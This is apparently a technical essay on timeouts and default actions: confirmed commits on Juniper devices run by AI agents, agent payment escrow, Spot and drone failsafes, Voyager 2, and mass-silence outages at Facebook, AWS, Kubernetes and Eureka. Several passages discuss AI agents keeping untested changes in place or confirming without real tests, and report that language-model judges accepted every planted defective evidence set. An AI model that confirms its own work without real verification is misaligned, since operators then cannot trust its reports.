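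Juniper's *Commit the Candidate Configuration Only After Confirmation Using NETCONF* describes the network equipment maker's version, which has the same ten-minute default. A client can postpone the restoration indefinitely by repeating the confirmed commit. An agent stuck in a loop could therefore keep an untested change in place without confirming it. The code that sends these commands should limit how many times the commit can be repeated.

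People more often make the opposite mistake of forgetting to confirm a good change. One engineer on the NANOG mailing list, a forum for network operators, sets the device's timer to five minutes and a kitchen timer to three as a reminder. DeLong (2022) replied in *junos config commit question* that the lost changes are easy to recover, because Juniper's software keeps them as an earlier version that the engineer can load and commit again. A change can be recovered the same way if an agent crashes after testing it but before confirming it.

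### A firewall rule that locks out the agent

Suppose an AI agent on a cloud server manages the firewall of a branch office. An engineer asks the agent to make the firewall accept management connections only from the head office. The agent writes the rule correctly but overlooks that its own server is not in the head office.

- 14:00:00: The agent sends the rule as a confirmed commit with a timeout of 300 seconds.
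- 14:00:01: The firewall applies the rule and starts the timer. It now drops everything the agent sends, including traffic on the open connection.
- 14:00:10: The agent tries to reconnect and gets no answer. It can neither confirm the change nor cancel it.
- 14:05:01: The timer runs out, and the firewall restores the old rule.
- 14:05:30: The agent reconnects, reads the configuration and reports that the change failed.

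The lockout lasts five minutes, or ten with the default timeout. It could end sooner if the firewall detected that the session had dropped. The rule that locked the agent out also blocked its confirmation, so the firewall undoes the change without anyone having to diagnose the mistake.

### What the confirmation has to prove

Many firewalls apply a new rule only to new connections. On such a firewall, the agent's open connection would still work at 14:00:10. If the agent confirmed over that connection, it would show only that the old connection was still open. The firewall would keep the rule, and the agent would be locked out once the connection closed. A script that always confirms two seconds after the change is just as useless, because it confirms without testing anything.

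Two tools that let language models configure Juniper devices handle this differently. One, described in Glama's *juniper-junos-mcp*, applies a change with a five-minute timer, opens a new session to the device and confirms the change only if the device answers. Ordinary code performs these steps, so the model can't skip the test. In the example, the new session would fail and the old rule would return when the timer ran out.

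The other tool is shigechika's *push_config*, which has a one-minute timer. According to PyPI's *junos-mcp*, the tool sends no confirmation if its health check fails, so the timer reverts the change. But the default check asks the device for its uptime over the existing session. On a firewall that leaves open connections in place, the check would pass even if the change blocked new ones, and the tool would confirm the change and make the lockout permanent. An earlier version used a ping, which fails on networks that block pings. The new default avoids those unnecessary reverts but misses this kind of lockout. An operator can supply a list of other checks, but the tool confirms if any one of them succeeds, so adding a strict check to a lax one doesn't help.

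An agent can also confirm a change by accident. Juniper accepts the command `commit check` as a confirmation, although it is normally used to check a draft for errors. An agent that ran it just to test a draft would make the pending change permanent. Under NETCONF, the confirming commit may also include new edits, which then take effect with no timer to undo them. The agent should not edit the draft until it has confirmed the first change.

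Even a new connection proves only that the device is reachable, so a rule that accidentally opened the firewall to the whole internet would pass that test. The check should cover what the change was meant to achieve and what it might break. In the example, connections from the head office and the agent's server should succeed, and one from an unrelated address should fail. The overnight agent should confirm its new route only when current prices are arriving over it.

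Zhang, Huang and Qiu (2026), in *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?*, tested how to judge such evidence. Their system, EvidenceNet, has no rollback timer, but it decides whether a change has worked, which a confirmation depends on. It specifies in advance which router must answer which query after a change. Each answer includes its source and the network's version, and any later change made through the system makes the answer outdated.

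In a replay of 45 recorded agent runs on networks of software routers, EvidenceNet correctly judged that the change had worked in 32 runs and failed in 13. A simpler method that looked only at the executed commands approved none of the runs. A confirmed commit that relied on that method would have reverted 32 good changes.

A second test used 27 sets of evidence that looked satisfactory but came from the wrong router, contained a substituted record or were out of date. A method that checked only the content accepted all 27, while EvidenceNet's fixed rules rejected them all. In the nine out-of-date cases, the network had broken after the evidence was collected. An agent should therefore run its test after its last change and immediately before confirming.

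Zhang and colleagues tested two language models as judges on 24 other sets of evidence, in which they had planted visible defects such as an old snapshot or a result that a later one contradicted. Both models, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.3 Codex Spark, accepted all 24. A short program written for the four kinds of defect rejected them all. Stronger models might do better, and the program would miss defects it wasn't written to catch. Still, where an operator can write the test as a fixed rule, ordinary code should decide whether to send the confirmation.

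### How agents use rollback in practice

The pages for the two Juniper tools don't report any trials with language models. The closest production results are in *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026), which describes AI agents that repair a major cloud provider's network. One agent makes a change and another checks the result. If the check fails or the network's health declines, the system restores the previous configuration. Malik, who works on Microsoft's Azure network, reports that the system did this in "a small percentage" of attempts and that every restoration finished within its time limit. The paper gives no counts, so readers can't tell how many bad changes the check missed.

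Malik's system undoes a change when a check fails. If an agent stops responding, the system alerts a person instead, so an agent that crashes between the change and the check could leave an untested change in place until somebody reacts. A timer on the device would undo the change in that case.

Zeng (2025), in *MCP-NET*, proposes that devices report to agents whether they support automatic rollback and how long the timer runs. An agent could then refuse to make a risky change on a device without rollback. Testing should cover this behaviour too. *NetConfArena* (2026), a benchmark for agents that configure networks, argues for evaluating how agents check and correct their changes, because the final configuration alone doesn't show this.

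### Refunds for unanswered requests in AGNT2

A network can similarly return a payment if no answer arrives in time. In *AGNT2*, Ruan and Zhang (2026) propose a blockchain network on which agents hire and pay each other. The calling agent puts its payment in escrow, held by the network's software, and sets a time limit that must allow for slow language models. If the hired agent answers in time, it receives the money. Otherwise, the request expires, and the network refunds the caller and lowers the hired agent's reputation score.

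The answer serves as the confirmation, so a wrong answer in the right format still releases the payment. Ruan and Zhang leave disputes about quality to future research.

An agent can also bundle requests that depend on each other. Say it offers 3 tokens for a transcript of a recording, 2 for a translation and 1 for a summary, and puts all 6 in escrow. The transcriber and the translator finish, and each receives a provisional credit. The summariser then crashes and misses its time limit. The network cancels both credits and returns all 6 tokens to the agent that made the requests.

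This protects the caller but leaves the agents that did their work unpaid. The paper says the rule leaves them no risk of partial delivery, but the transcriber has delivered everything and isn't paid for the computing time it used. The design hides results from outsiders until the bundle succeeds, but the translator has already used the transcript. The design also leaves reputation scores unchanged when a bundle fails, so the summariser loses no more than the other two. An agent hired for an early step should charge for this risk or ask for payment on delivery.

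Ruan and Zhang have built only part of this:

| Part of AGNT2 | Status |
|---|---|
| Escrow that pays all the agents in a bundle or none | Prototype, tested on a local blockchain |
| Refund of a bundle after its deadline | Prototype, but the caller has to claim the money |
| Automatic expiry and refund of a request | Design only |
| Provisional credits and hidden results | Design only |
| Rebuilding the list of pending payments after a crash | Future work |

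The prototype passed all 16 of its contract tests, including tests with an invalid signature and an expired deadline. The tests did not cover agents that try to cheat or faults in the part of the network that orders transactions.

The second row of the table matters most if the caller crashes. The caller's money then stays in escrow after the deadline because the caller isn't running to claim it. Even if the caller restarts, it may not know which payments are outstanding. One remedy would be to let any program trigger the refund after the deadline, with the money going only to the original payer.

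### What a revert can't undo

A revert undoes only what the enforcer controls. If one agent in an AGNT2 bundle has already shipped a parcel when another misses its deadline, the revert returns the payments, but the parcel still arrives. If the overnight agent emails customers about the new price route before confirming it, the router can restore the old route but can't recall the email. When a firewall closes a port that an agent opened by mistake, anyone who copied data in the meantime still has it.

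The agent should therefore leave irreversible steps until after the confirmation. *Guarded Commits* (2026) describes a way to control steps such as publishing a page. The agent never holds the password or key for the action. A separate program does, and it acts only after checking a record of the required approval. This works only if the agent has no other way to reach the service. The same program could delay the email until the new route has passed its test.

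A configuration rollback also can't undo some actions inside the device. The tool on Glama's page can shut down an encrypted connection between two offices to force it to restart. This changes no configuration, so the timer has nothing to restore. A revert can also have lasting effects on the device. One mode of shigechika's tool applies a change and deliberately lets it revert, because the two steps together can restart a service that has no restart command.

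A revert may also undo other people's later changes. Suppose the agent makes a confirmed commit at 14:00, and at 14:02 an engineer blocks an attacker's address through another session. If the agent never confirms, the revert at 14:05 may remove the engineer's block along with the agent's change. Enns recommends that the client lock the configuration first, so that nobody else can edit it. But according to a correction in the RFC Editor's *RFC Errata*, the lock ends with the session, even if the change persists. After reconnecting, the agent has to take a new lock and check for other edits before it confirms.

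Changes on other devices can also depend on the reverted one. Say an agent changes two routers that need matching settings, confirms the first change, then crashes. The second router goes back to its old settings, and the link between the routers fails. Testing both changes before confirming either, then sending the two confirmations together, makes this less likely but can't rule it out.

The old state may also be unsafe. Suppose attackers are breaking in through an open port, and the agent replaces the rule that opens it with a more selective one. If the agent crashes before confirming, the firewall restores the old rule and lets the attackers back in. To avoid this, the agent can first block the port completely, test that it can still reach the firewall and confirm the change. It then applies the selective rule as a second confirmed commit. If the agent crashes before confirming the second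 change, the firewall goes back to the complete block, which may stop some legitimate traffic but keeps the attackers out.

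## Robots, aircraft and spacecraft that lose contact

Unlike a firewall restoring an old rule, a robot or drone that loses contact may be on a staircase or above a road, and whatever it does next, even standing still, has physical consequences. Its timer has to run on board because messages from outside may not arrive, so the machine is the enforcer, and the person or program controlling it is the holder.

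### Spot's timed policies

Spot is a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics. Suppose an AI agent on an office computer drives one through a service tunnel to read gauges. According to Boston Dynamics' *Keepalive Service*, the agent can register a policy, which is a list of actions with a time attached to each. The documented example has four stages:

- 10 seconds: record an event.
- 15 seconds: start AutoReturn, in which Spot walks back the way it came.
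- 25 seconds: shut off motor power.
- 60 seconds: turn off the robot.

When the agent adds the policy, Spot returns an ID and starts a timer at zero. Each check-in for that policy resets the timer. If the agent checks in every two seconds, a five-second radio dropout triggers nothing. A 20-second dropout makes Spot start walking back, but the next check-in arrives before the motors stop.

Several programs can have policies on Spot at once. Each policy has its own timer, and checking in for one doesn't reset the others. If a mapping program also registers a policy that stops the motors after 25 seconds without a check-in, and the program then crashes, Spot stops in the tunnel even though the agent is still driving it and checking in. Stopping is right if Spot can't move safely without the map, but otherwise it is a false trigger. If Spot can do without a program, that program's policy should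 only record an event when the program goes silent.

A policy can also stay in force after the program that set it is no longer driving the robot. Spot numbers its leases, and a client can attach its lease to its policy. If the agent holds lease 6 and an engineer takes over with lease 7, Spot removes the agent's policy. If the agent had not attached its lease, the policy would have stayed in force and stopped the motors 25 seconds after the agent's last check-in, while the engineer was in control.

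Removing the old policy leaves the engineer without its protection. Spot automatically adds a policy for each new lease, but that policy only marks the lease as stale. The walk back doesn't carry over either, because Boston Dynamics' *AutoReturn Service* specifies that the feature works only for the user who was driving when it was enabled. The engineer has to register a new policy and enable AutoReturn again.

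### When the walk back takes longer than ten seconds

In the example policy, the motors are cut ten seconds after Spot starts walking back, so at one metre per second it covers ten metres. If it lost contact 40 metres beyond the last point with a signal, it stops 30 metres short of that point, and its computers turn off 35 seconds later. Repairing the radio link then no longer helps, and nobody may be able to fetch the robot, because Boston Dynamics recommends AutoReturn for places people can't enter.

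The motor cut should therefore come after the longest walk the operator wants to allow. Spot's maximum displacement setting limits the robot's straight-line distance from its starting point, not the length of its walk. A path that doubles back could be 60 metres long and stay within 20 metres of the start. At half a metre per second, that walk takes 120 seconds. If it starts at second 15, the motor cut should come after second 135, with some extra time for obstacles.

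A second timer can still stop Spot during its return. Boston Dynamics' *Robot Services* describes the E-stop, a software stop that turns off motor power when a registered controller fails to check in. The E-stop stays active during the return, so if its timer expires, Spot sits down and powers off wherever it is. Registering an E-stop controller also adds a keepalive policy with the same timeout. An operator who sets the motor cut for 150 seconds may still have a much shorter timer running.

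Boston Dynamics advises keeping the E-stop timeout as low as possible, because a robot walking unsupervised can endanger people nearby, but acknowledges that Spot's AutoReturn feature may not work well with a short timeout. The operator has to set the timeout to suit the site. Several minutes is reasonable in a sealed tunnel, but if Spot loses contact in a factory aisle full of staff, it should sit down where it is.

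Even without an E-stop, the walk back should have a time limit. A trapped Spot keeps trying to return, possibly until its battery is nearly empty. If something has blocked its old path, it may end up in a worse place than where it started. Cutting the motors at second 150 would stop a trapped robot while it still had enough charge to respond once the link was repaired, provided the policy also left its computers on longer than the example does.

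### Hold, return or land

A drone can't wait in the air indefinitely, because hovering drains its battery. *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*, from the documentation for the open-source autopilot PX4, ranks a drone's possible actions by severity. The mildest is a warning, followed by holding position, returning home, landing on the spot and stopping the motors. The most severe, flight termination, turns off all the flight controllers and can release a parachute.

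| Action | What the drone needs | When it is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | A position estimate and spare battery | The battery is low, or other aircraft need the airspace |
| Return | Its global position, a home position and enough battery | Home is too far away, or there are obstacles on the route |
| Land | A local position estimate | It is over water, a road or a crowd |
| Stop the motors | Nothing | It is in the air |

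PX4 waits in two stages when a drone loses the pilot's radio signal. During the first, the drone keeps flying according to the last position of the control sticks, so this timeout must be short. When it ends, PX4 treats the signal as lost and the drone holds its position, which gives the pilot time to reconnect or take over before the drone returns or lands. On long flights, the operator can lengthen this second stage so that the drone doesn't return home each time the connection briefly drops.

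Returning is dangerous if the battery won't last the trip. PX4 can compare the remaining flight time with the time needed to get home and start the return while the drone can still make it. But if PX4 measures the battery itself and the operator hasn't entered its capacity, the early return never triggers and PX4 gives no warning. The drone then turns back only when its charge falls to a fixed percentage, which may be too late if it is far away.

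Two failures together can produce an action the operator didn't expect. Suppose the operator has chosen "return" if the drone loses the pilot's radio and "land" if it loses the ground station, the computer that monitors the flight. If both links fail, PX4 takes the more severe action and lands. Landing in a lake destroys a drone that could have flown home. An operator who plans to cross water should choose "return" for both.

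ArduPilot, another open-source autopilot, doesn't automatically hand back control when the link recovers. According to ArduPilot's *Rover Failsafes*, a ground vehicle that has begun to return or hold keeps doing so until the user selects a mode on the transmitter. ArduPilot's *Plane Failsafe Function* describes much the same rule for aircraft, except that if the pilot moved the mode switch while the link was down, the plane enters the new mode on reconnecting. This stops a patchy link from turning the vehicle back and forth. It also means an AI agent's steering commands may have no effect after it reconnects, so the agent should first check the vehicle's mode.

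### The Fire Scout that did not turn back

On 2 August 2010, the US Navy was testing an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, from its Patuxent River base in Maryland. FlightGlobal (2010) reported that the operators lost contact about 75 minutes after takeoff. The helicopter's lost-link routine should have brought it back to base. Instead, it flew about 23 miles in the wrong direction and entered the restricted airspace around Washington.

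A Navy spokesman quoted in CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace* said the aircraft was about 40 miles from the city. The operators regained control after about 20 minutes by switching to another ground control station, then brought the aircraft back to a nearby airfield.

The Navy blamed a software anomaly. According to The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010), a command apparently reached the helicopter just as it was about to begin the lost-link routine, and the helicopter abandoned the routine although the link was still down. It would be safer for a late command to restart the countdown, as a check-in does on Spot, so that the routine would begin a little later if silence followed.

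Testers would not find this fault just by switching off the radio. They would also have to send single commands just before, during and just after the timeout. The Navy's MQ-8Bs had flown more than 1,000 hours by then, and the spokesman knew of no similar incident, which is plausible for a fault that depends on such close timing.

Other safeguards worked because they didn't depend on the routine. The helicopter's transponder, a radio that identifies it to air traffic control, signalled that it had lost communications. The Navy also stayed in touch with the Federal Aviation Administration, which tracked the flight. The Register describes a separate incident in which an MQ-9 Reaper drone over Afghanistan failed to follow its safety procedures, and a US fighter shot it down before it could cross the border.

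A geofence is a less drastic backstop. It is a virtual boundary that the autopilot compares with the drone's position, and it works even if the software never detects that the link has failed. PX4's development version allows two boundaries, one inside the other. The drone can hold at the inner one and end the flight only if it still crosses the outer one.

The gap between them must be wide enough for the drone to stop. For a multirotor drone, PX4 sets the minimum at *v*²/2*a*, where *v* is the top speed and *a* is the deceleration. At 12 metres per second and 3 metres per second squared, that is 24 metres, and the operator should add more for a tailwind or an inaccurate position. The ten-second gap in Spot's example policy needs the same kind of calculation, using time instead of distance.

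### Voyager 2 and a week without commands

The timers on Spot and the Fire Scout are mainly for broken links, but a link can also fall silent because nobody is sending anything. NASA's Voyager 2 space probe, launched towards Jupiter in August 1977, had a main radio receiver and a backup. Morrison and Samz's *Voyage to Jupiter* describes the rule for switching between them. If the main receiver got no command for seven days, the spacecraft switched to the backup. If the backup then got none for twelve hours, the spacecraft switched back to the main receiver.

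On 5 April 1978, after seven days without a command, the spacecraft switched to its backup receiver. (*Voyager Telecommunications*, by the JPL engineers Ludwig and Taylor, dates the switch to 6 April.) The main receiver still worked, as became clear when it came back on. The controllers had not sent a command in time, which on board was indistinguishable from a broken receiver.

Nobody had noticed that a capacitor had failed in the backup receiver's tracking loop, the circuit that keeps a receiver tuned when the signal's frequency changes. The frequency reaching Voyager from Earth changes constantly because the Earth's rotation carries the antennas towards the spacecraft and then away from it. The backup couldn't follow these changes, so the engineers couldn't get a command through.

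The main receiver then came back on. Morrison and Samz attribute this to the twelve-hour rule, while Ludwig and Taylor credit a command from the ground. The receiver accepted commands for about 30 minutes until an apparent power surge blew its fuses, and it never worked again. Neither account links the surge to the switching.

At this point no command could reach Voyager 2, not even one to change receivers. Only the timer could make the switch, after another seven days without a command. The engineers spent the week preparing and rehearsing. On 13 April the spacecraft switched to the backup, which gave them twelve hours before it would switch back to the dead receiver. At about 3:30 a.m. Pacific time, a station near Madrid sent a command. Signals took almost 27 minutes each way, and confirmation that Voyager had accepted the command arrived nearly an hour later. The controllers then sent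 commands for another nine hours.

Voyager 2 has permanently lost its main receiver, and its backup can pick up only a narrow range of frequencies, about 100 hertz compared with about 100,000 for a healthy Voyager receiver, according to Ludwig and Taylor. The ground station has to vary the frequency it transmits so that the signal arrives at a constant one. NASA's *The Voyager Uranus Travel Guide* says that an unexpected change of 0.25 °C in the receiver's temperature shifts the frequency it can receive by 96 hertz, enough to make it miss a command. Controllers therefore test for the right frequency about twice a week. After a change that warms or cools the spacecraft, they may wait up to three days before sending commands.

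The timer started this crisis with a false trigger, but without the timer the mission would have ended when the main receiver failed. A command to switch receivers would have had to come through the failed one.

The human controllers were the holder here, and they knew in advance when the timer would expire. An alarm on the ground after five days would have left them two days to send any command. They now normally send one each week just to reset the timer, though Ludwig and Taylor note that a mistake on the ground can still let it run out. People can also cut the link by accident. In July 2023, planned commands pointed Voyager 2's antenna two degrees away from Earth, and normal contact resumed only on 4 August (NASA, 2023).

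An AI agent can make the same mistake about a person's silence. If the trading firm's agent has orders to switch to a backup price feed after seven days without instructions, a long holiday could trigger the switch. The agent should first remind the staff that the deadline is near. It should also test the backup feed regularly to find faults before the feed is needed.

### Why the last stage should be the hardest to reverse

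With only one default action, the operator has to choose between acting early and acting rarely. Suppose Spot loses contact 100 times. The link recovers within 10 seconds in 80 cases, between 10 and 60 seconds in another 15, and never in the last 5. If Spot's only action were to turn itself off at 10 seconds, it would do so 20 times, 15 of them needlessly. If it waited 60 seconds, it would turn off only 5 times, but each time it would first stand for a minute where it lost contact, perhaps in a doorway.

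A staged policy can start the walk back at 15 seconds and still turn the robot off only 5 times. In the other 15 dropouts, the robot at most walks a short way and restarts its motors. Of the 20 links still silent at 10 seconds, only 5 are permanently lost, but every link still silent at 60 seconds is. The policy should therefore leave the action that is hardest to reverse until last, when it is least likely to be a mistake.

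Turning the robot off also prevents remote recovery. While Spot's computers are running, a check-in can reset the timer and the agent can restart the motors. Once the computers are off, somebody has to go to the robot, so any stage that might restore contact has to come before the shutdown.

Each later stage should also require less than the one before it. If a drone flying by itself loses its position estimate, PX4 tries to return it home, which requires a valid global position. If that fails, PX4 lands the drone, which requires only a local position estimate. With no estimate at all, the drone just descends. Similarly, Spot needs a clear path to walk back but only a patch of floor to sit down.

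A vehicle that waits for contact to return must keep enough energy for its final fallback action. PX4's recommended battery setting has the drone return at one level of charge and land at a lower one, however likely the link is to recover. A drone that kept holding to see whether the link recovered would eventually run out of power and crash.

Voyager's power supply lasts for decades, so it can wait much longer. When the command-loss timer expires, the spacecraft now tries its spare hardware in turn until it receives a valid command, and repeats the procedure up to four times. Two weeks after the first attempt, it begins a stored program that collects scientific data and sends it to Earth for as long as the spacecraft works. Controllers loaded early versions of this program in 1978, after the main receiver failed. The program can run even if the remaining receiver has also failed, but nobody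 could then stop it.

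## When the default action fires on many holders at once

Spot's policies and Voyager 2's timer each act on a single machine, but a coordinator or cloud service may monitor thousands of holders under the same rule. A single holder that falls silent has probably failed, but when a thousand fall silent together, the fault is more likely in the network or the enforcer. In that case, the default action hits a thousand working holders.

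Suppose a coordinator watches 100 agents, each with a 0.5% chance of crashing in any five minutes. If the crashes are independent, the chance that ten or more happen in the same five minutes is about one in nine billion. Ten agents that fall silent together therefore almost certainly share a cause. The count doesn't identify that cause, which could be a broken network link that leaves all ten working or a power cut that stops them all.

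### Facebook's name servers, October 2021

Facebook connects users to its large data centres through many smaller sites. These sites also host name servers, which translate a name such as facebook.com into a server's numerical address. Each site announces to the rest of the internet that its name servers can be reached there. According to Facebook (2021), a name server withdraws this announcement if it can't reach the data centres, because that suggests a fault in its own connection. When only one site has the fault, withdrawing is the right default action, since users' queries then go to another site.

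On 4 October 2021, during routine maintenance, somebody issued a command meant to assess the capacity of the backbone, the private network that links these sites. The command disconnected the whole backbone. An auditing tool should have blocked the command but had a bug. Every site lost contact with the data centres at once, so the name servers at every site, though still working, withdrew their announcements.

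The internet company Cloudflare saw a burst of routing changes from Facebook at 15:40 UTC and found the routes to its name servers gone by 15:58, according to *The Router Change That Deleted Facebook* (2026), which also cites Reuters' figures for the outage of nearly six hours and 3.5 billion users. Cloudflare's *Understanding how Facebook disappeared from the Internet* says that, from outside, it looked as if someone had pulled the cables from all the data centres at once.

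Facebook's apps would have failed even if the name servers had stayed reachable, because the data centres were cut off. But the withdrawal made the repair harder, because many of the internal tools engineers use to investigate outages depended on the name servers. The normal and backup connections to the data centres were also down, so engineers had to go there in person, and the buildings' security slowed them further.

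Each site acted on its own evidence, without knowing how many others were doing the same. A site could instead check over the public internet whether other sites were still announcing their routes, and keep its own announcement if most had just withdrawn theirs. The sites would need to wait for different, random times before withdrawing, because if they all acted in the same second, each would find the others still announcing.

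### Amazon's server leases, October 2025

Amazon's EC2 service rents out virtual machines that run on Amazon's physical servers. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains that a management system keeps a lease on each physical server and renews it by completing a check with that server every few minutes. If the lease lapses, the default action is to start no new virtual machines on that server until the management system has a new lease. Virtual machines already on the server keep running.

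The checks depend on DynamoDB, an Amazon database service. On 19 October 2025, a delayed program overwrote the current list of DynamoDB's network addresses with a much older one. The program had checked that its list was newer, but only before the delay. A second copy of the program then deleted the old list as out of date, which left DynamoDB with no address in the region. A fencing token, checked at the moment of writing, would have prevented the overwrite.

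The rest of the outage went as follows, in US Pacific time:

- 11:48 p.m.: Programs can no longer find DynamoDB. The manager's checks fail, and its leases start to lapse.
- 2:25 a.m.: Engineers restore the addresses, and the manager begins to set up new leases across the region.
- 4:14 a.m.: The manager is still making no headway. After trying several other remedies, engineers limit incoming work and restart some of the manager's machines.
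- 5:28 a.m.: Every server has a lease again, and some launches of new virtual machines succeed.
- 10:36 a.m.: Another system finishes clearing its backlog of network settings, without which new virtual machines had no connection.
- 1:50 p.m.: EC2 is back to normal.

DynamoDB was unreachable for 2 hours and 37 minutes. Restoring the leases took another 3 hours and 3 minutes, although nothing was wrong with the servers.

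The manager had so many leases to set up that its attempts timed out before it could complete them, and each failure added more work to the queue. AWS calls this congestive collapse. Suppose that 10,000 servers need leases, the manager handles 50 attempts a second, and each attempt expires after 60 seconds. In the first minute, 3,000 servers get a lease. The other 7,000 attempts expire, and 7,000 retries join the queue behind them. If the manager has to work through the expired attempts first, it reaches the retries at second 200, when they are 140 seconds old and have also expired. From then on it processes only expired attempts and never sets up another lease.

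Engineers can break this cycle by emptying the queue and letting in, say, 40 servers a second. Each attempt then succeeds almost immediately, and the remaining 7,000 servers get their leases within three minutes. In the real outage, restarting the manager's machines emptied their queues.

The first fault then triggered other default actions. Amazon's load balancers spread traffic over many machines and drop any that fail a health check. EC2 was starting new machines before their network settings arrived, and the health-checking system put some of them into service. Checks therefore failed on healthy machines, which left and rejoined the service from one check to the next. The extra load slowed the checks, and an automatic failover removed more capacity. At 9:36 a.m. engineers switched off that failover, which brought the healthy machines back.

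Redshift, an Amazon service for analysing data, replaces a machine when its credentials expire without being refreshed. During the outage, it tried to replace machines whose credentials had expired, but EC2 couldn't start new ones. The affected clusters stayed unavailable, the last of them until 4:05 a.m. on 21 October, more than 14 hours after EC2 had recovered. An enforcer that replaces silent holders should make sure it can start a replacement before it gives up the original.

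### Counting the silent holders before acting

Kubernetes limits how fast it acts on silence. If a node (a computer it manages) sends no heartbeat for 50 seconds, Kubernetes marks it as unhealthy. After five more minutes, it starts to evict the node's containers, deleting them so that replacements can start on other nodes.

Kubernetes' *Nodes* sets out the limits, which apply separately to each zone, a part of the provider's infrastructure that should fail independently of the others. The default values come from Kubernetes' *kube-controller-manager*, updated in April 2026 for version 1.36:

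- Kubernetes normally evicts containers from at most one node every 10 seconds.
- If at least 55% of a zone's nodes are unhealthy, and at least three of them, it slows down to one node every 100 seconds. In a zone of 50 nodes or fewer, it stops.
- If a whole zone is unhealthy but other zones are not, it evicts at the normal rate, because the other zones can take over the work.
- If every node in every zone is unhealthy, it evicts nothing, on the assumption that the fault lies between the nodes and Kubernetes' own control plane.

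Netflix's Eureka, a registry where running copies of a program, called instances, list themselves so that other programs can find them, uses a single threshold. Spring's *Configuration Properties*, which covers a widely used Java version, lists the defaults: each instance sends a heartbeat every 30 seconds, and Eureka removes it after 90 seconds without one. In self-preservation mode, Eureka stops removing silent instances altogether.

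According to DZone's *The Mystery of Eureka Self-Preservation*, each of *N* instances should send two heartbeats a minute, and Eureka enters self-preservation mode if it receives fewer than 2 × *N* × 0.85. With 100 instances, the threshold is 170. If 16 fall silent, the other 84 send only 168. The count drops below the threshold within a minute of the failure, before the 90-second leases expire, so Eureka removes none of the 16.

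The table compares the two systems when some of 100 holders fall silent at the same moment. The Kubernetes nodes are all in one zone.

| Silent holders | Kubernetes | Eureka |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Reaches the last node after about 7 minutes | Receives 180 heartbeats a minute and removes all 10 |
| 20 | Reaches the last node after 9 minutes | Receives 160 and removes none |
| 60 | Reaches the last node after 1 hour 44 minutes | Removes none |
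| 100 | Evicts nothing | Removes none |

Suppose a network fault cuts off 60 of the 100 nodes and engineers fix it after 20 minutes. Kubernetes would have evicted the containers from all 60 nodes in under 16 minutes at the normal rate, but at the reduced rate it evicts them from nine nodes before the network returns.

The result depends on how the operator divides the nodes. Suppose the same 100 nodes are in two zones of 50. If 30 nodes in one zone fall silent, or even 49, Kubernetes stops evicting in that zone. If all 50 fall silent, it evicts at the normal rate and finishes the whole zone in 14 minutes. That makes sense if the zone has lost power. If the zone has only lost its connection, the old containers may still be running when their replacements start, so the work still needs fencing tokens.

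### What the safeguards cost

If a power cut has actually killed all 100 nodes, or 16 of the 100 instances registered in Eureka, the safeguards still leave everything in place. Other programs keep finding the dead instances in Eureka and sending them requests. DZone points out that Eureka's safeguard stays on until the heartbeats recover. Any instance that dies in the meantime also stays listed.

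This safeguard works worst in small groups. In *Instances not being removed from Eureka* (Spyker, 2013), a developer testing with as few as two instances asked why a terminated one stayed in the registry for hours. With two instances, the threshold is 3.4 heartbeats a minute and a single survivor sends two, so one ordinary crash looks like a network failure. When the developer turned self-preservation off, dead instances expired as expected. Requiring a minimum number of silent holders before the safeguard applies, as Kubernetes does with three, avoids this problem.

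A DZone article found that the mode was usually a false alarm and advises turning it off unless network faults are common. That advice is too general. A dead entry in a registry causes a failed request, and the caller can usually try another instance, whereas removing most of a registry by mistake can take down every program that relies on it. The tradeoff is different for an exclusive file lock, because nobody else can use the file until somebody releases it.

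Two measures reduce the downside of this safeguard. Even in self-preservation mode, Eureka removes an instance that asks to be removed, so a holder that shuts down properly never adds to the backlog. An enforcer that has stopped acting should also call a person, who can find out whether the building has lost power and then release everything with one command. Without that call, a safeguard meant to prevent mass false triggers leaves the default action undone when many holders really have failed, and nobody notices.

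Limiting the speed of the default action is often better than stopping it completely, because the action still makes some progress if the failure is real. AWS, for example, plans to cap how much capacity a single load balancer can remove when failed health checks cause a failover.

### Letting the holders back in

Holders that fell silent together usually return together. At Facebook, power use at individual data centres had dropped by tens of megawatts. Restoring it suddenly could have damaged electrical systems, and a surge of traffic could have caused new crashes, so engineers raised the load gradually. They had practised in "storm" drills, which take a whole data centre or region offline, though none had simulated the loss of the backbone. Amazon's engineers had no established procedure for restoring the leases, and AWS is now building tests for that recovery.

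Suppose *N* holders all try to renew at once, the enforcer handles *r* attempts a second, and an attempt expires after *T* seconds. The last holder in the queue succeeds only if

*N* / *r* < *T*.

In the example with 10,000 servers, the left side is 200 seconds and the right side is 60, so the system jams. The operator can work this out before any outage.

One remedy is to stagger the renewals. If each of the 10,000 holders waits a random time of up to 300 seconds before its first attempt, the enforcer receives about 33 requests per second, which is within its limit of 50. Holders should also vary the interval between later heartbeats slightly, so that they don't drift back into step. Kubernetes similarly refreshes its stored copies of the cluster's data at a random interval, between 12 and 24 hours by default.

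Staggering relies on every holder cooperating. With an admission limit, the enforcer decides how many attempts to accept based on how many it can complete, and immediately gives the rest a time to retry. Rejecting attempts early is better than letting them age in a queue. AWS intends to base one of its own limits on queue length.

The timeouts must allow for the slower return. In Spring's version of Eureka, an instance whose heartbeats keep timing out increases the delay between them, up to ten times the usual length. After a long outage, a healthy instance may therefore stay silent for another five minutes, although Eureka may remove it after 90 seconds. Self-preservation prevents these removals at first. But once 86 of 100 instances have returned, they send 172 heartbeats a minute, and Eureka starts to remove the other 14, even if they are healthy and about to send their next heartbeat.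 To prevent this, an enforcer that recovers from an outage should restart every holder's timer and add the longest wait that a returning holder may need.

### When every agent uses the same model

AI agents that run on separate machines and networks can still share a point of failure, because many call the same provider's language model. Anthropic's Claude had an outage on 29 September 2026 from 14:23 to 16:27 UTC, according to NoCrash's *Claude / Anthropic outage on September 29, 2026* (2026). Jones (2026) reports in *Claude Outage Disrupts AI Services, Raises Crypto Concerns* that it affected the programming tool Claude Code and the API, through which other companies' agents reach the model. NoCrash, which monitors automated workflows, writes that work stops in such an outage, and that many operators learn of it hours later from a customer or a backlog of failed runs.

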